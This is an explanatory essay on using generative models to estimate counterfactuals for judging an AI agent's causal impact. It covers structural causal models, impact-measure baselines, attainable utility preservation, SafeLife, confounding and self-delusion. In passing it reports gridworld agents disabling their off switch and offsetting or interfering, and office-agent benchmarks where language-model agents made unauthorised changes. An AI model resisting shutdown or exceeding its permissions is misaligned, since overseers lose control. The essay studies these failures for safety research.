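# Can generative models supply trustworthy counterfactuals for judging what an AI's action caused?

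## What it means to say that an AI's action caused an outcome

To say that an action caused an outcome is to compare what happened with what would have happened if the action had been different. Philosophers and statisticians call the second course of events a counterfactual. Nobody ever observes it, so anyone who makes a causal claim has to infer it from something else, such as an experiment, a theory of how the system works, or experience with similar cases. A company that asks whether its AI system did damage, or which of the system's decisions led to a failure, is therefore asking partly about events that never occurred.

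Researchers have begun to produce accounts of those events with generative models, which are machine-learning models that learn the patterns in a body of data and can then produce new data of the same kind. Language models, which write text, are the best-known example. Others produce images, video or predictions of how a robot's surroundings will change. A generative model can write or simulate what would have followed a different action in as much detail as anyone wants, but it is difficult to know when to believe the result.

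Suppose an online shop has put an AI agent in charge of its servers. The agent is a language model that reads monitoring data and runs commands. One night it restarts a database server, and the shop then loses customer orders. Would the shop have lost them without the restart?

Some numbers make the case definite. On 20% of the occasions when the agent faces this choice, the server is already failing. The chance that the shop loses orders depends on the server's condition and on what the agent does:

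| Condition of the server | Chance of loss with a restart | Chance of loss without a restart |
|---|---|---|
| Failing (20% of cases) | 40% | 80% |
| Healthy (80% of cases) | 10% | 5% |

A restart halves the risk for a failing server and doubles it for a healthy one. The engineers who review the incident know this from long experience, but they cannot tell whether the server was failing that night.

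### One outcome seen, one missing

The standard vocabulary for such cases goes back to the 1920s and, as *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) recounts, to the study of randomised experiments. Its central concept is the potential outcome, which is the outcome a case would have under a given action, whether or not anyone took that action. Each night has two potential outcomes, Y(1) if the agent restarts the server and Y(0) if it leaves the server running. Each equals 1 if orders are lost and 0 if none are.

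The individual effect of the restart is the difference Y(1) − Y(0). It equals +1 if the restart destroyed orders that would otherwise have survived, −1 if it saved orders that would otherwise have been lost, and 0 if it made no difference. The shop lost orders after a restart, so Y(1) is 1 and the effect must be +1 or 0. Which one it is depends on Y(0), which no one could observe because the restart happened.

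Nobody can observe both potential outcomes on the same unit, so nobody can observe the effect. The statistician Paul Holland called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference in *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986). In one of his examples, a fourth-grader who spends a year on a new arithmetic programme cannot also spend that year on the old one. In another, most people feel they can see both outcomes of a light switch by flicking it twice, but only because they assume that the room has not changed in between. They would lose that confidence if the light had been flickering by itself all evening. Engineers can similarly restore a saved copy of a server and run it again, but this does not bring back that night's customers or the traffic from other systems.

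Holland also insisted that an effect is always relative to some other cause. The numbers above compare a restart with leaving the server alone. The effect could be different if the restart were compared with one an hour later, or with calling a human engineer.

Statisticians mostly deal with the missing outcome by estimating average effects instead of effects in single cases. If the agent restarted every server, whatever its condition, the shop would lose orders in 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 10% = 16% of cases. If it restarted none, the shop would lose orders in 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 5% = 20%. On average, then, a restart lowers the chance of loss by four percentage points. An experiment that assigned restarts at random could measure this, because it would reveal Y(1) on some nights and Y(0) on others. But the four points are the net effect of nights on which a restart saved orders and nights on which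 it destroyed them, so the engineers can't tell from the average which kind of night they are looking at.

### Structural causal models and the three steps

To get from averages to a particular night, one needs a description of how each outcome comes about. A structural causal model provides it. In the definition that Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, use, the model has four parts: the variables it explains, the background variables it leaves unexplained (the noise), a probability distribution over that noise, and one equation for each explained variable. The equations have the form

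vᵢ ← fᵢ(paᵢ, uᵢ)

where paᵢ stands for the direct causes of vᵢ and uᵢ for its share of the noise. All the randomness sits in the noise. Once its values are settled, the equations settle everything else, and a "case" in such a model is simply one setting of the noise.

An intervention, written do(a), replaces the equation that normally determines the action with the constant a and leaves the other equations unchanged. Solving the altered equations with the same noise values gives the potential outcome for that case. Structural equations can therefore define potential outcomes, and under common assumptions the two frameworks are formally equivalent.

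*Structural counterfactuals* (Judea Pearl, 2013) gives a three-step procedure for computing a counterfactual from such a model. The first step, abduction, infers the noise from what actually happened. The second changes the action by replacing its equation with a constant. The third predicts the outcome using the changed equations and the inferred noise. Pearl describes these steps in terms of time, as explaining the past, changing history slightly, and predicting the new future.

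A two-variable model illustrates the steps. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, borrow an example in which someone offers you $10,000 for calling a coin flip correctly. The variables are your guess and your winnings, and the coin is the noise. Under the model's equation, you win $10,000 if your guess matches the coin and nothing otherwise. Suppose you guess heads and lose. In the abduction step, we infer from your loss that the coin came up tails. In the action step, we change your guess to tails. In the prediction step, we keep the coin at tails and find that you win. Guessing tails would have won you $10,000 on that flip, even though neither guess is better on average.

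The same steps apply to the server example, but with probabilities. Suppose the noise consists of the server's condition and a number u, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Under the equation for loss, the shop loses orders whenever u is below the percentage in the table for that condition and action. For simplicity, also assume that the agent's decision to restart was independent of the server's condition.

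Abduction starts from the fact that the shop restarted the server and lost orders. Failing servers account for 8 of the 16 percentage points of loss under a restart, so the chance that this server was failing rises from 20% to 50%. If it was failing, u was below 0.40; if it was healthy, u was below 0.10. We then change the action to "no restart" and predict the outcome. A failing server loses orders for any u below 0.80, which includes all of its remaining range. A healthy one loses them for any u below 0.05, which includes half of its remaining range. The chance that the shop would have lost the orders anyway is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%.

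The 75% is far from the 20% that holds for unrestarted servers in general. The difference comes entirely from the first step, which uses the loss as evidence about what sort of night it was. The 75% also depends on the rule about u, which was chosen for convenience, for lack of a better one, and not derived from data. Other rules reproduce every percentage in the table but give a different answer.

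### Three questions about one restart

Engineers who study the incident can ask what usually follows restarts, what restarts do on average, or what this restart did. People confuse these questions because they are worded similarly, but they can have opposite answers.

Conditioning measures what usually follows restarts, by counting the losses among logged cases with a restart. The loss rate could be anywhere from 10% to 40%, because it depends on which servers the agent tends to restart as well as on what restarts do. The average effect of restarts is a question about intervention, and the answer is a loss rate of 16% with a restart against 20% without one. Whether this particular restart made the difference is a counterfactual question, and under the model above there is a 25% chance that it did.

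Pearl arranged these questions on a ladder, whose rungs Bareinboim and colleagues describe as seeing, doing and imagining. They prove that data from one rung are almost never enough to answer a question on a higher one without further assumptions. They also use a single set of equations to model an invented population in which doctors give a drug mostly to patients with a symptom that marks natural resistance to the disease. Among patients who take the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of the rest. Survival would be 25% if everyone had to take the drug and 40% if nobody could. Of the untreated patients who died, only about 2% would have survived if they had taken it.

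Different tasks in AI safety require different rungs of the ladder of causation. An impact measure is a penalty that discourages an agent from disturbing its surroundings more than its task requires. Its designer wants to know, before the agent acts, how the results of the action would differ from those of some alternative. This is a question about intervention, because there is no outcome yet to learn from.

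Assessing harm requires a counterfactual. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) measures harm by comparing how a person fared with how the same person would have fared under a default action, which is the alternative the assessor takes as the baseline. Forecasting harm also requires a counterfactual, because two actions with equal average results can differ in how many people they leave worse off.

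Attribution, which means tracing an outcome to a particular action or step, also needs the counterfactual. It usually relies on the probability of necessity, which is the chance that the outcome would not have occurred without the action, given that both occurred. For the restart, this probability is 25%. *Sufficient Causes* (Pearl, 2019) connects the probability of necessity to tort law, where a defendant owes damages only if the damage, more probably than not, would not have occurred without the defendant's action. By that standard, the restart did not cause the loss. An engineer who knew only the average effect of restarts could say that they are good policy, but could not settle the claim of a customer whose order disappeared.

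### How a generative model could supply the missing outcome

The simplest method uses text. Language models learn to continue documents, so an engineer can cut off the incident log at the restart, write in that the agent left the server running, and have the model generate a hypothetical log of the rest of the night. The engineer can also directly ask the model what would have happened. *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yan and Hu, 2026), a survey of this work, distinguishes prompts of the form "What if I do...?" from "What if I had done...?"

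The difference matters for the edited log. If the engineer deletes everything after the restart, the model has no information about how the night turned out, so even a perfect continuation would only reflect the 20% chance of loss on a typical night without a restart. To infer what would have happened on that particular night, the engineer has to use evidence from the real ending, as abduction does.

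World models, which are learned models that predict how an environment responds to actions, offer another way to produce counterfactuals. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes a loop in which the model encodes an observation into an internal state, uses that state and an action to predict the next state, and repeats. Engineers can try out other behaviour in the same model without collecting new real-world data. Google DeepMind (2024) used the heading "Generating counterfactuals" for videos from its world model Genie 2 that begin from the same frame and diverge as a player presses different keys.

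In the stricter sense of the word, a shared starting frame is not quite enough. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) makes the point with a boat that takes a heading while an unseen current pushes it. For any other heading, a standard world model predicts the average over all the currents the boat might have met. But the boat's actual position reveals how hard the current pushed on this occasion, and the paper's method puts that information to use:

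estimated outcome under a′ = observed outcome + prediction for a′ − prediction for a

Here a is the heading the boat took and a′ is the alternative. The observed outcome already includes the effect of the current, so the world model is used only to estimate the effect of turning. With this correction, the predictions explained 86–96% of the variation in the true counterfactual outcomes on four simulated systems, up from 38–46%, with no retraining.

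The correction works when the action and the hidden disturbance affect the outcome separately, as an engine and a current roughly do, but it fails when the disturbance changes what the action accomplishes. A worn motor, for example, delivers only part of the power an operator commands. The database server is more like the worn motor, because a restart helps or hurts depending on the hidden condition.

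A deep structural causal model is designed to carry out the three steps. *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned SCMs* (Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman, 2023) explains how one is built. An analyst supplies the diagram of which variables cause which. For each equation, a neural network learns from data to turn simple random noise into realistic values of a variable given its causes. Some of these networks can also run backwards, from the observed outcome to the noise that would have produced it. The analyst can then change the action and run the network forwards with that noise to produce a counterfactual.

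Researchers have applied the method to medical images and other data too complex to model with handwritten equations. In *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport*, De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker (2025) object that much of this work does not guarantee that the data determine a single counterfactual, since models that fit the data equally well can produce different ones.

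### Why the idea is attractive

Many of the events people most want to understand cannot be run again. The shop cannot bring back its customers and repeat the night, and no one would crash a live payment system to see whether an agent's earlier decision had mattered. *Valerant* (2026), which uses a world model to explore and map game environments, says that we can observe only the outcome of the action taken, and that learned world models are a practical way to explore what other actions would have led to.

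Language models also have broad knowledge. Their training data cover much of what people have written about how databases fail, how customers behave and how organisations respond, and *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that agents built on them use this background knowledge for tasks as different as web research and robotics. Similarly, an experienced engineer reviewing an outage has never seen this exact night without the restart, but she has seen many servers, so her judgement is useful. A model whose judgement came close to hers could review thousands of incidents, including ones for which nobody has written down a causal diagram.

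Early test results give the idea some support. Zhao and colleagues report that advanced language models do very well on a standard test of counterfactual reasoning. However, the test uses simple questions that each state a single premise and ask what would have happened without it. An outage involves long records, several interacting events and conditions that nobody logged, and according to the survey, success on the test is unlikely to carry over to such cases.

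An experiment on a mobile network is more informative about the server case. In *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026) treat a language-model agent and the network it configures as one structural causal model, and ask what would have happened if the operator had given the agent a different instruction. Their system keeps the agent's random draws, infers the network's hidden conditions from the original episode, and replays the episode in a simulator under the new instruction. The researchers used an emulator in place of the real network, so they could rerun it with the same random seed and obtain the true answer.

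Over 100 test cases, an imperfect simulator that used evidence from the original episode predicted data throughput with an average error of 0.15. A fresh run of the "real" network that ignored the episode had an error of 0.28. However, the simulator had an advantage few engineers will have, because it was a simplified version of the emulator that served as the "real" network.

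## Choosing what the AI is supposed to have done instead

A model can generate the missing outcome only after someone has decided what the AI would have done instead. The shop could compare the database restart with leaving the server running, with a call to the engineer on duty, or with a year in which it never installed the agent. Each comparison requires a different prediction, and some are much harder to make than others.

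Researchers ran into this problem while designing impact measures, the penalties on how far an agent changes the world. Their agents learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and adjusts itself to collect more reward. A designer can easily reward such an agent for crossing a room, but can't list everything it should leave alone on the way. If a vase stands on the shortest path, the agent will walk through it. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, therefore subtract a general penalty from the reward for the task:

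total reward = task reward − β × d(actual state, default state)

Here d measures how far apart the two states are, and β sets how heavily that distance is penalized. With a suitable β, the penalty is larger than the benefit of the time saved by walking through the vase, but smaller than the reward for making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs.

In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) split the design of such a penalty into three problems: choosing the default world, deciding which differences from it matter, and predicting what an action will do. Choosing the default would be trivial if only the agent changed its surroundings, but people and natural processes change them too, and the agent should not be penalized for those changes.

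### Baselines and the cases that break them

Researchers call the default state the baseline. The simplest candidate is the starting-state baseline, the state of the world when the agent began work. Krakovna and colleagues show its flaw in a small simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a diner who will eat it. Eating the dish is irreversible, so an agent penalised for every lasting departure from the starting state takes the dish off the belt before it reaches the diner. This behaviour is known as interference.

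The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The diner eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to intervene. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017), Armstrong and Levinstein use a version that diverges earlier, in which nobody ever successfully turns the AI on. Krakovna and colleagues use a "no-op", an action with the same effect as switching the agent off for one step.

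The inaction baseline fails in a different way. Suppose the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline, and the agent is penalized for it at every step. Its best plan is to rescue the vase, collect the reward, and then put the vase back on the belt to break, a behavior researchers call offsetting.

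To prevent offsetting, the stepwise-inaction baseline replaces only the agent's last action with doing nothing. The agent is penalized for the rescue once, when it happens. After that, the vase is safe even if the agent does nothing, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back.

However, the stepwise baseline misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on a belt and the vase breaks two steps later, both worlds contain an intact vase at the moment of comparison. By the time the vase breaks, the baseline includes the breakage too. The usual fix is an inaction rollout, in which a model predicts what would happen from the actual state and from the baseline state if the agent did nothing. The penalty compares these two futures, and the vase breaks only in the one that starts from the actual state.

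Rollouts still leave a gap. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020), a forum post by Krakovna, gives the example of an agent driving a car that accelerates along a straight road towards a red light, where a pedestrian is crossing. The rollout predicts the collision and penalizes the agent for it at the moment of acceleration, whether or not the agent later brakes. At the next step, doing nothing means rolling through the light into the pedestrian, so the agent gets no further penalty for doing that and may well get one for stopping. The older inaction baseline handles this case correctly, because it compares the collision with what would have happened if the car had never set off.

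Braking and putting the vase back both undo an effect of the agent's own earlier action, but braking is right. Krakovna concludes that the difference is whether the effect was part of the task. She suggests returning to the inaction baseline and using the task reward to preserve the task's results, for example by rewarding the agent for as long as the vase is intact instead of once for moving it.

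Naiff and Goel also discuss a future-inaction baseline, the world in which the agent takes no further action from now on. With this baseline, the designer doesn't have to reconstruct a past that never happened. For a single action it gives the same comparison as stepwise inaction with rollouts, but the agent can also use it to compare a whole plan with stopping now. However, the forecast has to end at some point, and damage that occurs after that isn't penalized. Offsetting can also return within a long plan.

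Stepwise and future inaction share the assumption that doing nothing is harmless, but a driver who does nothing on a winding road will crash. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent driving the car would therefore not be penalized for spilling coffee in it, since the crash would have spilled the coffee anyway. Following the road might be a better default, but they found it hard to define such a default without referring to the particular task.

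Another proposal is to compare the agent's behaviour with what people expected it to do. People expect drivers to steer, so on this view ordinary driving has almost no impact, while falling asleep at the wheel has a lot. This matches how people ordinarily talk about impact. But finding out what people expected takes work, and they may disagree or have no definite expectation.

| Baseline | Diner eats the sushi | Agent has rescued a vase | Agent puts a vase on the belt | Driver on a winding road |
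|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Agent stops the diner | Agent leaves it safe | Agent pays when it breaks | Default is the car before the trip |
| Inaction since the start | No penalty | Agent puts it back to break | Agent pays when it breaks | Default is a car that never left |
| Stepwise inaction | No penalty | Agent leaves it safe | No penalty for the breakage without a rollout | Default is a crash |
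| Future inaction | No penalty | Agent leaves it safe, unless a long plan includes offsetting | Agent pays if the forecast runs long enough | Default is a crash |
| Expected behaviour | No penalty | Depends on what people expect next | Agent pays if nobody expected it and the model foresees the breakage | Default is normal driving |

### Where the prediction enters the formulas

Krakovna and colleagues compare two states by what the agent could still reach from each. The reachability R(x; y) is 1 if x and y are the same state, and shrinks by a factor γ, at most 1, for every step the agent needs to get from x to y. If the agent can never get there, R is 0. Relative reachability averages the loss over all states s:

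d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/|S|) Σₛ max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0)

The actual state is sₜ, the baseline state is s′ₜ, and |S| is the number of possible states. For example, a room with two vases, each whole or broken, and 50 places where a robot can stand has 200 possible states. If γ is 1, only lasting losses count. With both vases whole, the robot can reach all 200 states. Breaking one vase puts 100 of them out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5, and breaking both puts 150 out of reach, for a penalty of 0.75. A cruder measure, which only checks whether the agent can get back to the baseline, gives the maximum penalty in both cases, so an agent that has broken one vase has no reason to spare the other.

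The stepwise version replaces each R with an average over an inaction rollout:

RVₛ(xₜ) = (1 − γ) Σₖ γᵏ R(xₜ₊ₖ; s)

where xₜ₊ₖ is the state after k more steps of doing nothing, and γ is now below 1. The penalty compares RVₛ(s′ₜ) with RVₛ(sₜ). Predictions therefore enter twice. The model has to supply the baseline state s′ₜ, one step of inaction away from the previous state, and then every later state in both rollouts.

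Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced attainable utility preservation, or AUP, which looks at the agent's ability to pursue other goals. For each of a set of auxiliary goals, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most future reward the agent could collect under goal i after taking action a in state s. With ∅ for the no-op, the formulas are:

penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

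AUP reward(s, a) = task reward(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

The scale is usually the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅), which keeps the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary goals, and λ sets the penalty's strength. The default enters only through Qᵢ(s, ∅), a single learned number for each goal that summarizes what the agent could achieve after one step of inaction, so no model has to draw or describe the default state. The goals can be random, and as few as five were enough in the tests.

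Comparing an action with only one step of inaction can make the penalty too small when effects are delayed. Suppose the designers will shut the agent down unless it disables its off switch within two steps, and the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on. With the discount factor Turner and colleagues used, 0.996, disabling the switch now is worth 250. Doing nothing now is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next step, so the penalty is only 1. A rollout that kept the agent passive until the shutdown would give a penalty of about 250.

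### From gridworlds to SafeLife

The first tests took place in gridworlds, which are simulated rooms of a few dozen squares. Krakovna and colleagues scored agents from 0 for bad behavior to 1 for intended behavior. Agents without a penalty scored 0.8 in the sushi restaurant and 0.98 with the vase. The sushi score fell to 0 with relative reachability and the starting-state baseline, and the vase score fell to 0 with discounted relative reachability and the inaction baseline. Agents with the stepwise baseline did well on both. A badly chosen default therefore made agents behave worse than they did without a penalty. The researchers computed every default with a perfect model of the environment, so faulty prediction did not cause these failures.

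Turner and colleagues found a similar pattern in five gridworlds. AUP with the stepwise baseline, rollouts and a perfect model succeeded in all five. With the inaction baseline, the agent offset its own rescue of the vase. With the starting-state baseline, it interfered with a process it should have left alone and disabled its off switch. A version that learned its values from experience and used no rollouts failed only on the off switch.

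In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) tested a default that the agent learned for itself. The agent earned extra reward for remaining able to do possible future tasks, but only tasks it could also have done under the default. It estimated the default by trying no-ops, and assumed that nothing would change wherever it had not tried one. When a neural network estimated the values, the agent interfered with the sushi 0.64 times per episode without a default and 0.05 times with one. The learned default worked about as well as an exact one, although the effects of doing nothing are easy to learn in a gridworld.

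SafeLife is a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells live or die depending on their neighbours, so a small disturbance can spread far. Wainwright and Eckersley introduced it in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), where they wrote that impact measures needed further research before anyone could use them in large, changing environments. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tested AUP in SafeLife, using learned values for a single auxiliary goal. In a task where new cells kept appearing at random, the AUP agent caused 39% as many side effects as an agent without a penalty and earned 111% as much reward. In three tasks without random cells, it caused about 28%, 63% and 75% as many side effects.

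The same experiment included a simpler penalty on any difference from the starting grid. In two of the tasks without random cells, this penalty prevented more side effects than AUP did. When cells appeared at random, the agent trained with it wandered erratically and usually earned no reward. The starting state is a reasonable default only in a world that doesn't change on its own.

In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) called such early results promising for some types of side effect, but found important problems remained and related them to basic design decisions.

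### What a generative model would have to predict

Suppose the shop's agent has managed its servers for a year, and the engineers want a generative model to supply the default. Under the starting-state baseline, the model has nothing to predict because the engineers can look up how the system was configured on the first day.

If the alternative is one step of inaction, the model only has to predict the next few minutes of a server that the agent leaves running. The agent's logs contain many examples, because it leaves servers running on most nights, but those servers may have been healthier than the ones it restarted.

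Longer periods of inaction are harder to model. Vika notes that a rollout needs only a partial model of the environment that predicts what follows from the no-op, whereas comparing whole plans requires a model of every action the agent might take. But an agent on duty rarely does nothing for a week, so the logs may contain no example of it. If it did happen, someone would notice and step in, so the model has to predict how the engineers would respond as well as what the servers would do.

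"The agent was never deployed" is the most demanding default to model. Without the agent, the shop might have hired a night engineer, bought different software or released fewer updates, and its records can't show how that year would have gone. Records from other shops would help only if those shops resembled this one. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, by Armstrong and Levinstein, defines its baseline by conditioning on the AI not having been turned on, but notes in a footnote that a counterfactual definition may suit people who care about what the AI causes. For a counterfactual, the model would also have to use what actually happened that year, such as traffic peaks and hardware faults, as in the abduction step of Pearl's procedure.

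Even an excellent model could not get such a year right in detail. Naiff and Goel observe that lifting a finger can eventually change the weather, and therefore which people are born. Any generated year would thus differ from the real one in countless ways that don't help the engineers judge the agent. They would have to generate many alternative years and compare only broad, predictable quantities, such as the number of lost orders.

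If the alternative is what people expected the agent to do, the model must first work out what they expected and then predict the results. A language model may be better suited to the first step than the second, since people write a great deal about how they expect a job to go.

### Defaults for language-model agents

Two tests from 2026 with language-model agents avoid most of this forecasting. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts AUP to an agent that plays MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventures with labels for lying, stealing and other ethical violations. Five smaller language models score each available action on matters such as harm and honesty. The penalty for an action is the total distance between their scores for it and their scores for the default action. After each step, the system increases the weight of the penalty if the agent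 has committed an avoidable violation and reduces it otherwise. In ten runs of 100 steps of one game, with a target violation rate of 10%, the rate fell from 21.5% to 10.9% and the average reward fell from 54 to 49.

These games have no option to do nothing, so Overman and Bayati had a language model count each action's violations and took the action with the fewest as the default. They scored actions only on violations beyond the default's, so the default always scores zero, even in a scene where every choice is bad. This rule is workable, but it rests on an ethical judgement about the options and involves no prediction of what would have happened without the agent. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that choosing a baseline is "non-trivial in some domains".

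*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) uses what the user has permitted as the baseline. Each of its 201 office tasks specifies which emails, calendar entries and support tickets the user has authorised the agent to change, and a program checks the agent's changes against that list. Eleven language models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of 2,211 runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. In one type of task, the user asks for a reply to a customer's email and the agent also comments on an internal ticket about the same problem. An inaction baseline would count both the reply and the comment as changes, while the permission list rules out only the comment.

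The results depend heavily on what the list permits. When a request is ambiguous, the benchmark permits no changes until the agent has asked the user a question. Excluding tasks with ambiguous requests lowers the share of successful runs with unauthorised changes from 12.8% to 4.1%. The paper calls its boundary an "explicit, auditable default rather than a universally correct boundary". The benchmark measures whether agents stayed within their permissions, not whether they did damage.

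### A choice that accuracy cannot settle

Even if a model could predict every alternative perfectly, the engineers would still have to choose which one to compare with the agent's action. In the server example, the shop loses orders in 16% of cases if the agent always restarts the server and in 20% if it never does. If the engineer on duty would instead have tested the server and restarted it only if it was failing, the shop would lose orders in 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 5% = 12% of cases. Always restarting therefore lowers the risk by four percentage points compared with doing nothing, but raises it by four points compared with calling the engineer. Both figures are correct. Which one the shop should use to judge the agent depends on what the shop was entitled to expect, and better data about servers would not settle that. The definition of harm by Richens and colleagues also requires a default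 action, so anyone using it has to make the same choice.

Krakovna replied to a related worry in the discussion of her post, saying that a baseline describes what happens by default, not what should happen. It is used to filter out events that the agent did not cause. This is a good answer for a robot with an off switch in a room that is otherwise in order. It is less convincing when there are several ways of doing nothing, or when the agent has a duty to act. Krakovna and colleagues say that the right default policy may not be obvious in many settings, and they leave the choice to future work.

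A gridworld in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) shows how much can depend on this choice. The setting comes from the Chinese story of Sima Guang, a boy who smashed a water vat to save a child who had fallen in. In one layout, the vat stands on the agent's shortest path. An agent that pursued only its own goal smashed the vat and freed the trapped person in 98.7% of episodes. With a penalty for side effects, the rescue rate dropped to 0.3%. It rose to 99.8% when the researchers added a reward for improving the other person's situation. If the vat stays whole in the default world, smashing it counts as damage, however accurately a model predicts that world, so the researchers had to add the value of the rescue separately.

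Perhaps the default could come from a model of normal human practice. Turner made a similar suggestion in the discussion of the same post, which was to train a simpler, "dumber" policy that captures what should normally happen and measure the agent's impact against that. Language models make the idea more practical because they are trained on many accounts of how engineers, drivers and office workers do their jobs. The shop could ask one what a night engineer would have done about the server and check the answers against what its own engineers do on other nights, which would make part of the choice a question of fact.

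But someone still has to choose what counts as normal practice. The average night engineer may restart servers without testing them, while a careful one never does, and the agent looks worse compared with the careful one. Normal practice can also be bad. If everyone in the trade skips backups, an agent that skips them has no impact by this standard, and if users expect an agent to lose orders, it has little impact when it does. The standard will also shift as agents take over people's work, since there will be less recent human practice to learn from. The shop would do better to decide before anything goes wrong to compare the agent's work with, say, its own written procedure for engineers on duty. A generative model could then try to predict what following that procedure would have led to.

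## Why predicting from an action differs from intervening

Once the engineers have chosen an alternative action, they can write it into the log and let a generative model continue the log. The model predicts what usually followed that action in its training records. That can differ from what would happen if someone took the action, because whoever acted in those records may have had reasons that the records leave out.

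Suppose the shop trains a model on logs from the years before it had an agent. The engineer on duty tested each server, restarted 90% of the failing ones and 10% of the healthy ones, and logged the action and the result but not the test. With the loss rates given earlier, 1,000 such nights look like this:

| Condition and action | Nights | Nights with lost orders |
|---|---|---|
| Failing, restarted | 180 | 72 |
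| Healthy, restarted | 80 | 8 |
| Failing, left running | 20 | 16 |
| Healthy, left running | 720 | 36 |

The model has no data on the servers' condition. In its logs, there were 80 losses in 260 nights with a restart (31%) and 52 losses in 740 nights without one (7%), so it predicts that a restart more than quadruples the risk. But restarts lower the risk on average, from 20% to 16%, so the prediction gets the direction of the effect wrong even though it describes the logs perfectly.

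The server's condition is a confounder, meaning that it influences both the action and the outcome. The engineers mostly restarted servers that were already in trouble, so restarts would be associated with losses even if restarting didn't cause them.

### Adjusting for the server's condition

Both figures for a restart are averages of the same two loss rates, 40% for failing servers and 10% for healthy ones. They differ in the weights. Of the 260 restarted servers, 69% were failing, and conditioning uses that share:

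P(loss | restart) = 0.69 × 40% + 0.31 × 10% ≈ 31%

An intervention restarts servers whatever their condition, so it uses the shares among all servers:

P(loss | do(restart)) = 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 10% = 16%

Statisticians call the second calculation adjustment for a confounder. For an outcome y, an action a and a confounder c, the general formula is:

P(y | do(a)) = Σ_c P(y | a, c) P(c)

Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022) explain the difference in *Causal Machine Learning* with a lawn sprinkler whose running time depends on the season. In ordinary records, the running time helps predict the season, and therefore how much it has rained. If a farmer sets the sprinkler by hand, the running time no longer helps predict the season, so the calculation omits the term linking them. In the server case, the omitted terms are the engineers' 90% and 10%.

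The shop can't make this adjustment from its logs, because they don't include the server's condition. More logs of the same kind would only let the model estimate the 31% and the 7% more precisely.

### A prize, a frog and a model that believes its own guesses

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) showed that a model can make a similar mistake about its own actions. In the paper's example, a prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and the other box holds a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records don't include what the expert knew.

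When the model only observes the expert, it gives each box a one-half probability of holding the prize before the expert acts. When the expert opens box 1, the model infers that the prize is there, since the expert would otherwise have opened box 2. It then predicts a prize with certainty and is right every time.

Now the model plays in the expert's place. It still gives each box a probability of one half, so it picks one at random, say box 1. This choice enters the record, and the model draws the same inference from it as it did from the expert's. It predicts a prize with certainty whichever box it picked, but the box contains a frog half the time.

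If θ stands for the box that holds the prize, the model has calculated:

P(prize | a) = Σ_θ P(prize | θ, a) P(θ | a) = 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1

A random pick is no evidence about where the prize is, so the model should have kept the original probabilities for θ:

P(prize | do(a)) = Σ_θ P(prize | θ, a) P(θ) = 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½

Ortega and colleagues call the error self-delusion and stress that avoiding it requires knowing the causal structure. If a stagehand waited for the choice and then put the prize in the chosen box, the records would look the same, but it would be right to be certain that the prize is in that box.

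Repeated choices can make the delusion stronger. In the same paper, a model imitates an expert who plays five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The model settled on a wrong machine in two of three runs when it treated its own past choices as evidence, but ended up mostly on the best machine in all three when it treated them as interventions.

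The model gets stuck because it treats choosing a machine as stronger evidence for that machine than a failure to pay out is against it. An expert is six times as likely to pick machine 3 if machine 3 is the best as if machine 4 is. A failure of machine 3 to pay out is only three times as likely if machine 4 is the best as if machine 3 is. A model that tries machine 3 and wins nothing therefore doubles its odds that machine 3 is better than machine 4.

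A hidden common cause is behind both self-delusion and ordinary confounding in observational data, so the footnote in which Ortega and colleagues call them unrelated seems too strong. The errors enter at different points, though. In ordinary confounding, someone infers the wrong effect from records of other people's actions, as with the 31% for restarts. In self-delusion, the model predicts the expert correctly, and the error arises when its own output replaces the expert's.

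An agent trained on the shop's logs could make either mistake. It could avoid restarts because they are correlated with losses. Or it could restart a server at random, raise its estimate that the server was failing from 20% to 69%, and then replace a healthy machine. An action that an engineer types into a log to see what follows is like the agent's random restart. Nobody chose it because of the server's condition, so the model shouldn't treat it as evidence about that condition.

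### When the two predictions agree

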